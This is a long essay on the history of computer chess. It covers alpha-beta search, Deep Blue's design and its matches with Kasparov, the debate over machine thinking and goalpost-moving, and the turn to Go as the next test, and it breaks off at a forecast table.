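Psychologists have tested the second statement in the argument, that the best chess players are exceptional thinkers in general. Hearst himself supplied some of the evidence when he and John Knott reviewed research on chess masters, including those who can play many games at once without seeing a board. According to *Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013), one of their findings was that these masters' general memory is no better than the average person's.

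*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of many earlier studies and found that better players tended to score higher on tests of reasoning, knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. The correlations averaged only about 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For reasoning, the correlation was about 0.3 in children and teenagers and about 0.1 in adults. It was also lower among officially ranked players than among unranked ones.

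These correlations are small. With a correlation of 0.24, we should expect a player who is one standard deviation above a group's average at chess, and so better than about 84% of the group, to be only about a quarter of a standard deviation above average on the other test. That is less than 4 points on an IQ scale. The figure for ranked players may understate the relationship, because people who do badly at chess tend to give it up, and those who remain differ less from each other. Still, if we know only that someone plays excellent chess, we can predict rather little about how they would do at other things.

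Playing chess might also make people better thinkers, but there is not much sign that chess skill transfers to other tasks, even in people. In *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (2016), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined studies of schoolchildren who took chess lessons. The children improved by about a third of a standard deviation more than those in comparison groups. However, few of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so the gain may have come from the novelty or the extra attention. In 2017, Sala and Gobet found that better-designed studies showed smaller benefits.

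This is evidence against the second statement, but it can't settle whether a machine needs general intelligence to play chess. Everyone in these studies could hold a conversation, learn a new job and find their way around an unfamiliar town, so they all had far more general intelligence than any chess program. The tests only measured differences among them. Until the 1950s, all chess players were people, so nobody could tell from watching them whether the game required general intelligence.

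## How did Deep Blue win without general intelligence?

Deep Blue was the first machine to beat a reigning world chess champion in a match, so it provided evidence that no study of human players could. It chose its moves using a tree search and an evaluation function, both of which Shannon had described in 1950. It stood out for how many positions it could search, how few of them it wasted time on, and how much chess knowledge its builders had put into the evaluation function.

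### Which positions the program can skip

How many positions a program can skip when it uses minimax depends on the order in which it looks at the moves.

*A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) illustrates this with a small tree. White is to move and can play L or R. Each side always has two legal moves, and the program looks three single moves ahead.

| White's move | Black's reply | Scores after White's two possible next moves | Best that White can get |
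|---|---|---|---|
| L | L1 | 5, 4 | 5 |
| L | L2 | 6, 1 | 6 |
| R | R1 | 9, 7 | 9 |
| R | R2 | 3, 2 | 3 |

Suppose the program works down the table from the top:

1. It scores both positions after L1 and finds 5 and 4. White would take the 5, so Black can hold move L to 5 at most.
2. It turns to L2 and finds a 6. White could already get 6 there, so Black would choose L1 instead. The program skips the other position. It happens to be worth 1, but it could be worth 100 and Black would still choose L1. Move L is worth 5.
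3. It scores both positions after R1, and White would get 9. This doesn't settle anything, because Black may have a better reply.
4. It scores both positions after R2 and finds 3 and 2. Black would choose R2, so move R is worth only 3, and White plays L.

The program has scored seven of the eight positions, so it has saved little work. If it had looked at R2 before R1, it would have found that R was worth at most 3. White already has a move worth 5, so the program could have dropped R without looking at R1, and it would have scored only five positions.

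Programmers call this method alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score White is already sure of, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to. In step 2, beta was 5, so the program abandoned L2 as soon as it found a higher score. The method never changes the final choice of move, because it skips only positions that could not have affected that choice.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a program looks eight half-moves ahead (four moves by each side), with 35 legal moves at each turn. If it skips nothing, it reaches 35^8 final positions, or about 2.25 trillion.

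The mathematicians Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out how few positions alpha-beta needs to examine if the program always tries the best move first. With W moves at each turn and an even depth of D half-moves, the number is W^(D/2) + W^(D/2) − 1. For 35 moves and 8 half-moves, that is 35^4 + 35^4 − 1, or 3,001,249. The exponent is D/2 instead of D because, to show that White can get at least a certain score, the program needs only one good move at each of White's turns but has to check every reply by Black. So the number of lines multiplies by 35 at every other turn instead of at every turn.

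Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, the full search would take a little over three hours, and the search with perfectly ordered moves would take about 0.015 seconds.

No program orders its moves perfectly, since that would require finding the best move before searching, but Marsland describes several ways to make good guesses. The program can try captures first, starting with those that take the most valuable pieces, because a capture often refutes a bad move. It can keep a list of moves that refuted one line and try them early in others. It can also search a short distance, record the best move in each position, and use that record to order a deeper search.

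*Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) examined three strong programs, one each for chess, checkers and Othello. Among the positions where a program could cut its search short, the paper measured how often the first move tried was enough to do so. Well above the bottom of the search tree, it was enough over 90 to 95 percent of the time. Near the bottom, where most of the positions are, the rate fell to roughly 90 percent for the chess and checkers programs.

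They also collected earlier estimates of how much chess programs searched compared with the minimum. The machine Belle came within a factor of 2.2 and a later machine, Hitech, within 1.5. Even if Deep Blue had been as wasteful as Belle, its 0.015 seconds would have become only about 0.03. (The three programs they tested came closer to the minimum when they searched to an odd number of half-moves than to an even number. That makes Hitech's figure more impressive, since it comes from searches eight half-moves deep.)

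A program can save more work by storing the results for positions it has already searched, because the same moves played in a different order often lead to the same position. Plaat and colleagues found that this cut the minimum amount of searching by a factor of about four for a chess search nine half-moves deep.

In a serious game a player has about three minutes for each move, enough for Deep Blue to examine 36 billion positions at 200 million a second. A program that skipped nothing could search six half-moves deep and get a little over halfway through the seventh in that time. Alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering could finish twelve.

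### Why the strategy that Shannon thought weak won

Shannon compared two ways of limiting the search. What he called a type A program follows every legal move to a fixed depth. A type B program follows only the moves that look promising, and continues each line until the position is quiet enough to evaluate.

Shannon expected type A to be slow and weak. By his figures, three moves for each side give about a billion positions. Even if the machine evaluated each one in a millionth of a second, which he considered very optimistic, it would need more than 16 minutes per move and 10 hours for its moves in a 40-move game. It would also stop after three moves on each side, even if a king was in check at the time. One of the masters in de Groot's experiments had considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

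For type B, Shannon sketched two rules. The first has the program follow a line until the position is quiet, which requires, for example, that no piece is attacked by a less valuable one. The second rates each move for plausibility, giving high ratings to checks, captures and attacks and low ratings to most other moves. The further the program goes down a line, the higher the rating a move needs to be considered. He thought a computer with both rules would play a fairly strong game at about human speed.

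Shannon underestimated type A partly because he did not take alpha-beta into account, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*. With 30 legal moves at each turn and perfect ordering, alpha-beta reduces his billion positions to about 54,000, which his imaginary machine could have searched in about a twentieth of a second.

The rule for discarding moves was also hard to write. Shannon warned that a good move may look bad at first, such as one that leaves a piece where the opponent can take it. Slate and Atkin, who had given up selective search for their own program, thought the main danger was discarding a key move near the start of the search, because nothing later could make up for it. If a rule keeps the right move 95 percent of the time, and a winning line needs ten such moves, the rule keeps the whole line about 60 percent of the time. Marsland concluded that these methods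 were generally unreliable and that programmers should avoid them. Alpha-beta is safe because it discards a move only after proving that the move cannot affect the result.

Hardware helped type A as well. Ensmenger notes that full-search programs got stronger on every faster computer, without any new ideas about chess. The basic method was also simple and hard to break. In 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a chess program into 1,024 bytes of memory, enough for about 1,000 characters of plain text. Programmers could change the evaluation function without touching the search, then see at the next tournament whether the change had helped.

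The tournament evidence took a few years to become clear. At the first world championship for computers, in 1974, a selective program called Chaos beat the favorite, Slate and Atkin's full-search program Chess 4.0, though the Soviet program Kaissa won the event. At the 1980 championship, Chaos tied for first place with Belle, a machine with special hardware for chess, and Belle won the playoff convincingly. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) called this perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. One playoff could not prove the point alone, especially since the two machines differed in more than their strategy, but other programmers reached the same conclusion from their own work. Blitz began as a selective program, and its programmers often found that the time saved by discarding moves was not worth the risk. They moved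 to a Cray supercomputer, stopped discarding moves, and won the next world championship in 1983.

Programs abandoned the part of Shannon's preferred strategy that had failed, which was throwing out moves that looked implausible, but they kept his rule of following a line until it was quiet. They needed that rule because a search that stops at a fixed depth can badly misjudge a position. In one position that Marsland describes, Black is bound to lose a queen to a bishop but can delay the loss by pushing four pawns, one at a time, into the bishop's path. A search eight half-moves deep ends just after the bishop takes the fourth pawn, with the queen still on the board. The program therefore scores the line as a queen saved for four pawns, when Black is about to lose the queen too. Programmers call this the horizon effect, and searching unsettled positions further makes it less common.

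### What IBM built

Deep Blue grew out of Deep Thought, a machine that Feng-hsiung Hsu began as a student at Carnegie Mellon University. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a chess machine like Belle ran perhaps a thousand times faster. In 1989, Deep Thought won the world computer chess championship and a $10,000 prize as the first program to reach a rating of 2500, a level at which a human player can reasonably hope to become a grandmaster. It also played Kasparov, who beat it easily.

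The machine that beat Kasparov eight years later was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, or nodes. Each node controlled 16 of the 480 chips that IBM had made only for chess. Each chip could list the legal moves in a position, evaluate the position, and run a short alpha-beta search. The processors searched the first part of the tree and passed the positions at its edge to the chips, which searched the last few half-moves.

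*Deep Blue* (2002), by the machine's builders Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, reports that each chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The whole system examined about 100 million a second when there were many forcing moves and about 200 million in quieter play. It averaged 126 million over the longer searches of the 1997 match, so the familiar figure of 200 million is a little high.

In three minutes Deep Blue typically followed every line for about twelve half-moves, close to what the arithmetic above allows. It then followed selected lines much further, some to several times that depth. If one move in a position was clearly better than every alternative, the program searched that move more deeply, because a whole line of play may depend on it. It also extended lines in which a player had only one legal reply or faced a serious threat. Ensmenger gives Deep Blue's average depth as 17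 to 18 half-moves, which probably counts some of these extensions.

Deep Blue's search was mostly brute force, as people often say, but its chips also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Their evaluation function recognized about 8,000 patterns, including pinned pieces, pawns with a clear run to the far side of the board, rooks on open lines, and weaknesses around a king. The value of a pattern could depend on the situation, so the software reset many of the values before each search. For example, a gap in front of the king is dangerous while the opponent has a queen but matters much less after the players exchange queens.

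Deep Blue's chips could compute many features of a position at once, so its builders could add chess knowledge without giving up much search depth. In an ordinary program, every extra piece of knowledge takes time to compute, which makes the search shallower, and Ensmenger cites evidence that programs sometimes played better with less knowledge. Slides on the chip's design from the Hot Chips engineering conference call speed "secondary". The designers aimed to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books and to add terms for every known weakness of chess computers, and they left room for extra circuits in case a new weakness appeared.

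Deep Blue's builders supplied most of its chess knowledge. They chose the board patterns that the program evaluated and set the great majority of their values by hand, with advice from grandmasters. One software tool looked for patterns whose values seemed to make little difference, so that the team could redesign them. Another adjusted some of the values for king safety by comparing the program's choices with moves that grandmasters had played. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned to evaluate chess positions from self-play alone.

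Deep Blue also had data for the two ends of the game:

- A book of about 4,000 opening positions, which the grandmaster Joel Benjamin and three colleagues prepared by hand.
- A summary of 700,000 games by strong players. When the book ran out, this nudged the program toward moves that had worked well for others.
- Tables that gave the correct result for every position with five or fewer pieces on the board, and for some positions with six.

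The first and last of these let the program play some moves with little or no search. In 1950, Shannon proposed storing openings and remarked that this was "hardly 'cheating'", since chess masters also play their openings from memory.

### The two matches

Even specialists had disagreed about when a computer would get this far. Marsland recalls a 1984 panel where one programmer predicted that a computer would be the unchallenged expert at chess in five years, and two said around the end of the century. Ken Thompson, who had built Belle with Joe Condon, said "eventually". Marsland said never, or at least not until somebody knew the limits of human skill.

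Kasparov and Deep Blue first met in Philadelphia from 10 to 17 February 1996. Deep Blue won the opening game, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a game at normal tournament speed. Kasparov then won three games and drew two to win the match 4–2.

Davis, writing soon after that match, argued that Kasparov won because he could think beyond the game itself: he worked out what kind of opponent he faced, found its weaknesses, and steered play toward them, which the program couldn't do to him. Davis may well be right, but Kasparov was also a stronger player than the 1996 machine, and the score can't distinguish between the two explanations.

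IBM's team then rebuilt the machine. They more than doubled the number of chess chips, from 216 to 480, redesigned the chips to recognize more patterns, and roughly doubled the speed of the search. The rematch took place in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997:

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Kasparov won |
| 2 | Deep Blue won |
| 3, 4 and 5 | Draws |
| 6 | Deep Blue won, in 19 moves |

Deep Blue won the match by 3½ points to 2½. Its builders received $100,000 from a fund that MIT professor Edward Fredkin had set up for the first program to reach the level of a world champion.

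Deep Blue did not adapt to Kasparov during a game. *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* (Taylor and Bringsjord, 1997) reproduces, from a mailing list, IBM's answers to common questions about the machine. In them, IBM says that the program did not learn about its opponent as it played, and quotes Murray Campbell, one of the builders, as saying "There is no psychology at work". The team could adjust the program between games, so people did any learning from one game to the next.

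### What Deep Blue could not do

Deep Blue could not play checkers, a much simpler game, because its chips generated only chess moves. It could not hold a conversation or explain why it had chosen a move. One of its builders sat at the board, read its moves from a screen and played them.

Deep Blue's limits were almost as severe within chess. Davis wrote that it had no idea of strategies, gambits or forks, which are attacks on two pieces at once. He posed questions such as what checkmate is and whether a bishop now on a black square will ever be on a white one. A harder question was whether there is a position in which White can give checkmate if it is White's move, and Black can give checkmate if it is Black's. A person who plays a little chess can work out that there is, for example one where each king is stuck behind its own pawns and an enemy rook is ready to reach the back row.

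Deep Blue used some of the facts needed to answer these questions. It recognized checkmate whenever one appeared in its search, and it never moved a bishop from a black square to a white one, because its chips never generated such a move. But these facts were built into the steps it followed, and no part of the machine could understand the questions, state the facts or combine them into an answer. Davis was describing the 1996 machine, but his examples apply equally to the one that won in 1997, because only its speed and evaluation had changed.

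Deep Blue's victory is enough to refute the claim that mastering chess requires general intelligence, because a program built only for chess beat the best player in the world. It won by a single point over six games, and a different match might have gone the other way. But if winning at that level required general intelligence, a machine that could not explain what checkmate is should not have come close.

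People needed general intelligence to build Deep Blue, since grandmasters prepared its openings and engineers chose what it should look for. But the claim that mastering chess requires general intelligence was about what the machine itself would need.

Deep Blue's design counts against the strongest form of the claim that playing chess well requires insight. Newell, Shaw and Simon had allowed that somebody might find a trick that played excellent chess without resembling human thought, and examining 126 million positions a second is a good example. The result alone does not refute the claim, because a score doesn't show how the winner chose its moves.

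The match could not test the method claim or the power claim, because both depend on what happened outside chess. Some early evidence about method came from Marsland, who thought in 1991 that computer chess had encouraged programmers to use search for planning and other problems. He also noted that game-playing programs were still the main application of alpha-beta, more than thirty years after Newell, Shaw and Simon published the idea behind it.

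## What did people conclude from Deep Blue, and why did the test move to Go?

Deep Blue made people choose between the two conclusions Shannon had described in 1950, admitting that a machine can think or denying that chess requires thinking. Well-known people reached each conclusion, some before Deep Blue had won a match.

### Does the machine think?

In February 1996, Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match. That one win was enough to change Hofstadter's mind about chess. The New York Times' *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* quoted him as saying, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He thought a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings, but he didn't conclude that Kasparov was a shallow thinker.

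The philosopher John Searle gave the same answer in the same article for a different reason. He called chess mathematically trivial, because every position has a best move, and said that a machine that finds it better than we do matters no more than a pocket calculator. He said human intelligence requires consciousness, and asked whether the computer worried about its next move. Hofstadter had changed his mind because of something a machine did, but no chess result could have changed Searle's, since winning or losing doesn't show whether a machine is conscious.

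Simon took the other side, telling the newspaper that human thought combines a great capacity for recognition with selective search, and that Deep Blue had some of both, in different proportions. He therefore called what it did thinking, though he admitted that he had not expected brute force to bring a computer level with people. The 8,000 patterns that Deep Blue's chips recognized support his view better than the article's example, which was that Deep Blue could discard useless moves as a human player does. Alpha-beta discards a move only after proving that it cannot matter, while a player discards it on a hunch.

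The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, reversed Hofstadter's comparison. Saying that Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess, he wrote, is like saying that an airplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He and Hofstadter agreed about what Deep Blue had done but used the word "thinking" differently. For Hofstadter it describes a way of choosing moves, as flapping is a way of flying, while for McDermott it describes the achievement. On either use, the claim that mastering chess requires general intelligence fails.

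In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov wrote that he got his first glimpse of artificial intelligence in the opening game of the 1996 match, when Deep Blue gave up a pawn in what he called a wonderful and extremely human move. The day after the 1997 match, his computer adviser, Frederic Friedel, said on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that when a curtain hides the player, people call the play intelligent if they find a person behind it, but call the same play number crunching if they find a box.

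Friedel's complaint is fair if we consider only the moves, but people also treat moves as evidence about the player. A person who plays like a champion can presumably also hold a conversation, because every human champion could. We can't infer the same about a computer that plays the same moves.

Kasparov's respect for the machine may have kept him from drawing the match. He resigned the second game in a position that looked lost. According to Friedel, he assumed that a computer playing so well would have calculated everything. Late that night his side discovered, with a computer's help, that he could have drawn the game. If he had, and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

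IBM gave the most dismissive answer. In its published answers to common questions, which Taylor and Bringsjord preserve, the company said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence, that it reacted rather than thought, and that it was less "intelligent" than the stupidest person. Larry Taylor, an AI researcher, admitted that the machine couldn't talk or tie its shoes, but protested that few problems had been more closely identified with his field since the 1950s than chess. He argued that imitating human thought was only one of the field's goals, and that solving hard engineering problems was another.

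IBM's engineers seem to have used "artificial intelligence" in a narrow sense. When asked how much work had gone into emulating human thought, Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's builders, said none, and added that it was not an artificial intelligence project in any way (Washington Examiner, *Be Afraid*, 1997). The philosopher Tim van Gelder, in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997), suspected a commercial motive as well. He thought IBM didn't want the public to see it as Dr Frankenstein, or to associate it with HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*. He was guessing, but his suspicion is a reason not to treat IBM's modesty as a neutral judgement of its machine.

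### Blind or narrow?

McDermott thought Deep Blue was at most "a little bit" intelligent because it was so narrow. It could win a game of chess, but it couldn't recognize a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He disagreed with the more popular argument that it was unintelligent because it searched "blindly" through millions of move sequences without understanding any of them.

McDermott argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, since intelligent steps would still need explaining. A brain presumably works because billions of neurons each carry out simple operations, none of them intelligent. So if somebody ever builds a truly intelligent computer, its individual steps will look as unintelligent as Deep Blue's.

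Chess players may reply that they know they don't work that way. McDermott answered that people are unaware of most of what goes on in their minds. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position with 10,000 others he has studied. The right comparison simply occurs to him, and we call this insight. If a computer did the same thing, we would see it laboriously check all 10,000 positions, and we would call it mechanical.

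McDermott's argument shows that unintelligent steps can add up to intelligence, but not that any particular set of them does. We have to judge that by what the whole machine can do, and Deep Blue could only play chess.

Davis had reached a similar position in 1996. He thought Hofstadter's forecast had failed, but that Hofstadter was profoundly right about the value of being able to step outside a task and think about it from a higher level. Davis credited Kasparov's win to this ability, but foresaw that a later program might defeat it within a chess match. Even then, he wrote, a reasoner who can abstract would be able to create and adapt far beyond one who cannot. Deep Blue won the next year, so Kasparov's ability to abstract did not guarantee victory. The part of Davis's argument that still stands is about how a reasoner deals with new tasks, which a chess match cannot test.

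Van Gelder explained Deep Blue's narrowness by distinguishing formal intelligence from common sense. Formal intelligence works in domains such as chess, where the rules define every move and nothing outside the board matters. People use common sense where nobody can list the options or say in advance what might be relevant. For example, the right answer to "How are you doing?" depends on who asks, where and in what tone. He thought Deep Blue had significant intelligence in one formal domain and none anywhere else. He expected AI researchers to solve the problem of common sense eventually, though it might take centuries.

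Some commentators took the match as a warning about the power of machines. A columnist in the Washington Examiner argued that Deep Blue had played the second game so much like a human that it had passed Turing's test, if only for chess. The columnist reasoned that since brains produce thought out of large numbers of simple events, sufficiently complex machines might do so too, and would grow beyond our control. The column cited Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, as saying that one can never know exactly why the machine made a particular move. It might not even make the same move twice, because its processors exchange messages in a slightly different order each time.

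The columnist admitted that restricting Turing's test to chess was a very big caveat. Little of the test is left without open-ended questions, and a program whose moves are difficult to trace may still be unable to do anything except play chess. John Arquilla, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, drew a more modest lesson for military power in *What Deep Blue Taught Kasparov* (1997). He suggested that armed forces looking for new efficiencies should study how to blend insight with number-crunching.

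### Moving the goalposts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett predicted on The NewsHour that skeptics would now start moving the goalposts. He said that Hubert Dreyfus, a guest on the same program, was already doing it, and that thirty years earlier Dreyfus had been sure no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus answered that he had never said so. He repeated his old defence of the line about amateur chess and claimed to have said from the beginning that computers could, in principle, play at world-champion level.

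Dennett and Dreyfus both misdescribed the 1965 report. In it, Dreyfus wrote that significant progress in chess would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort. That is weaker than saying that no machine could ever play chess, but it is hard to reconcile with his 1997 account. By then he was arguing that a fast enough computer could win at chess because the game is completely separate from the rest of human life, whereas everyday understanding depends on having a body and emotions. He now accepted that digital computers could master chess, but still held that everyday understanding was beyond them.

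Shannon's second answer, that chess doesn't require thinking, becomes the AI effect if people say the same about every task a machine succeeds at. But sometimes it is right to change a standard. A teacher who finds out that a student has memorized the answers to an exam can fairly set a different one. It would be unfair to set a harder exam each time the student passed if the teacher couldn't say what was wrong with the last one.

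It is reasonable to abandon a test if you can say what quality it was supposed to show and the machine passed without that quality. Hofstadter had expected a champion chess program to have general intelligence, and Deep Blue had none, so he had good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of it. He also kept the standard fair to people, since he didn't take back his opinion of Kasparov.

Hofstadter's next standard was riskier. He told The New York Times that music and literature, unlike chess, required a soul, although in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had put chess among the creative arts. He did at least say in advance that a computer producing music or literature at an artistic level would trouble him. Dennett asked Dreyfus to make a similar commitment by naming a few tasks that Cog, a humanoid robot Dennett was helping to develop at MIT, could never do, and promising not to complain later that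 the robot had done them in the wrong style.

After the 1996 match, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the new "arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested a computer that played Go or one that could fill in a tax form without getting an audit.

### Experiments on changing standards

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether news about AI changes people's standards. They became interested when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. They noticed that people discussing such milestones often sounded defensive and soon turned to what AI couldn't yet do, according to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023).

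The researchers listed 20 human attributes, ten of which people share with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten were distinctively human, such as having a sense of humor, being moral and feeling love. The researchers asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

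Then they split about 800 people into two groups. One group read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. The AI group rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than the tree group did. The researchers had also predicted that the AI group would rate logic, language and the other shared attributes as less essential, but this didn't happen.

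Santoro and Monin ran four experiments of this kind, with nearly 5,000 participants, in the months before ChatGPT appeared, and the results were consistent. In one, they only told people that AI was improving, and ratings of the distinctive attributes still went up.

Santoro and Monin named their finding the "AI effect", but the older idea of that name predicts that people will devalue an ability once a machine has it. The experiments found no sign of that. Participants gave more weight to other things instead. They were also rating what is essential to being human, which isn't the same as what counts as intelligence. Somebody can value kindness more without deciding that logic takes no intelligence. Reading one article is also a milder experience than watching a machine beat the world champion at a game one has studied for years.

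In *Moving the Goal Posts*, a later preprint, people who judged a sculpture made by AI and then one made by a person gave more weight to criteria that apply less well to AI, compared with people who judged only human work. So people do sometimes adjust their standards after seeing what a machine can make, but this doesn't tell us whether a particular critic of Deep Blue had a good reason for doing so.

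### Racing fruit flies

The match also led people to ask what computer chess had taught. John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, thought it had taught much less than it could have. In *AI as Sport*, a review for *Science*, McCarthy (1997) returned to Kronrod's comparison of chess with the fruit fly. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding racing flies, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast fruit flies.

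McCarthy took the amount of computation as a measure of ignorance. Deep Blue's level of play required many millions of times as much computing as a human player does, so in his view programmers had not understood how people manage with so little. He listed three things that people do at the chessboard and that programs would need for harder problems:

- People consider only promising moves. Early programs did this too, until programmers gave up selective search.
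- People remember why a move failed and don't examine it again in a similar position unless something relevant has changed. An early Soviet program could do this. Its successors spent most of their time rejecting the same moves over and over.
- People divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, analyse each part and then consider how they interact. Chess programs looked only at the whole board.

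To show why the third ability matters, McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play almost as well as on a normal board, because they could divide the position into smaller parts. Existing kinds of programs would have far more moves to consider at each turn, so they could not search deeply.

Chess programmers could answer some of this criticism. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, wrote that reusing conclusions from similar positions makes a chess program's search tree three or four times smaller, but the extra bookkeeping slows the program by about the same factor. Programmers who wanted to win therefore had no reason to use the technique. This is consistent with McCarthy's complaint that they had chosen the wrong aim. He proposed tournaments that severely limited computation, perhaps to one second per move on a single model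 of computer, so that only better ideas could win.

Studying chess outside the tournaments gave somewhat more insight into thinking. McCarthy mentioned the computer scientist Barbara Liskov, who showed that what chess books teach about certain endgames is closer to a way of comparing two positions, to see whether one improves on the other, than to a step-by-step procedure. This is useful to know about how people reason. But the claim was that building a champion would provide such insight, and it provided little.

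Ensmenger argues more broadly that the success of full-width search in tournaments overshadowed other problems and techniques in AI research, and that computer chess produced few fundamental theoretical insights. He compares this with genetics, where the choice of the fruit fly favored research on heredity and led to the neglect of embryology. But genetics gained a great deal of theory in return. In chess, he writes, computers got much better and "increasingly no one much cared".

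There is good evidence that this happened within computer chess, where programmers had almost completely abandoned selective search by the late 1970s. It is harder to show for AI as a whole. Ensmenger himself contrasts chess programs with approaches that relied on knowledge of a subject, such as rule-based expert systems, and those approaches had plenty of followers. In 1997, McDermott described steady progress in speech recognition and computer vision. Dennett called chess programming an offshoot of the most interesting work in AI, which suggests that it had not crowded out everything else.

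The method claim had more defenders. Schaeffer (2001) called research on computer games one of AI's important success stories and credited that success to major new algorithms as well as faster hardware. Hsu wrote that people were applying brute force to protein folding and scheduling, although he didn't say that they had learned it from chess. IBM promised that the kind of computer inside Deep Blue would run traffic control systems and internet applications. But this was a general-purpose IBM computer that could have done those jobs without the chess chips, so IBM's example is evidence about the hardware rather than the methods. By 2001 there was decent evidence that game research had produced useful techniques, but less that chess programs in particular had solved important problems elsewhere.

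### Why Go looked different

Go was an obvious choice for the next test because it was one of the few famous board games without a world-class program. By 2001, according to Schaeffer, backgammon, checkers, chess, Othello and Scrabble all had one. People had also expected Go to be difficult for computers long before Deep Blue. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote in *New Scientist* that a reasonable game of Go would be harder to program than a reasonable game of chess, because the principles of good Go are more qualitative and mysterious and depend more on judgement. He thought a programmer would have to either formalize those principles or design a program that learned.

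Dreyfus and van Gelder both attributed Deep Blue's success to chess being a formal, self-contained game. Go is one too, so they had given no reason to expect it to be different from chess. Two months after the match, the reporter George Johnson set out another argument, in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), for using Go as the test.

Johnson argued that the search in Go was too large. He assumed 200 legal moves in a typical position, so even a program that pruned efficiently would have to consider about ten thousand trillion possibilities to look fourteen single moves ahead. A machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to choose a move. He also argued that the search wouldn't help much anyway, because programs had no good evaluation function for Go.

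David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told Johnson that brute-force searching was "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and that a program has to "play smart like a person". His program, The Many Faces of Go, was meant to play this way. It recognized about 1,100 patterns, each of which suggested a sequence of moves, and had about 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group. It seriously considered only 5 or 10 of the roughly 200 moves available on a typical turn.

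Go programs played poorly. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, thought that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of learning the game. He said it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans. A foundation in Taiwan had offered $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion, and the offer was due to expire in 2000.

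Johnson concluded that a computer would need the intuitive knowledge that is "the hallmark of human intelligence", and that when one beat a Go champion it would be a sign that artificial intelligence was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". This revived, in a milder form, the claim that mastering such a game requires general intelligence. The claim that writing game programs would teach us about thinking was also applied to Go. Fotland said in 2002 that writing a strong Go program would teach us more about making computers think like people than writing a strong chess program, according to The Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002).

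By the standard suggested above, moving the test to Go was fair, because supporters of the move explained why Go was harder before a machine had won. But Johnson's argument had the same gap as Hearst's in the 1970s, since a program might recognize the patterns of Go and no others.

### The case for search

Hsu thought the pessimists were repeating the mistake of early chess programmers. In 2007 he predicted that engineers could build a world-champion Go machine within ten years by the same brute-force method that Deep Blue used. He wrote that the leading Go programmers all belittled that method, just as chess experts had forty years earlier.

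He first had to shrink the search tree. One technique lets a player who seems to be winning skip a turn. If the position still looks good after a shallower search, the program assumes the advantage is real and stops looking. Combined with alpha-beta, this appeared to reduce the effective number of moves at each turn to about its fourth root, which is fewer than 4 when there are 200 moves. For a search fourteen single moves deep, the number of positions falls from Johnson's ten thousand trillion to a little over 100 million, which Deep Blue could have searched in about half a second.

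The program would still have to judge the final positions. To find out whether a group of stones would live, it might have to search anywhere from 1,000 to a million further positions. Neighboring groups can affect each other, which could make the search far larger, but Hsu hoped to keep it in that range by storing the result of each local battle and reusing it until something nearby changed. This technique had gained nothing in chess, but he expected it to work in Go because most battles take up only a small part of the large board.

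He planned to make up for this with speed. He estimated that a modern chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, that several hundred such chips would give another factor of 100, and that ten years of hardware progress would give another 100, making a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. His gut feeling was that a trillion positions a second, about 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough.

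Go programmers were meanwhile making progress with a different method. In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom combined tree search with random sampling. His program, Crazy Stone, judged a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end, so it didn't need an explicit rule about which groups would live. It won the competition on the small 9 by 9 board at that year's Computer Olympiad. In 2008 a similar program, MoGo, beat the professional Kim Myungwan on the full board with a handicap of nine extra stones. Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a former champion, with four extra stones in 2013, and beat another leading professional, Norimoto Yoda, again with four extra stones, in 2014. That year Coulom told the magazine *Wired* that a program might beat a top player without a handicap in perhaps ten years, though he said he didn't like making predictions.

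The table compares these forecasts with AlphaGo's win in March 2016.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
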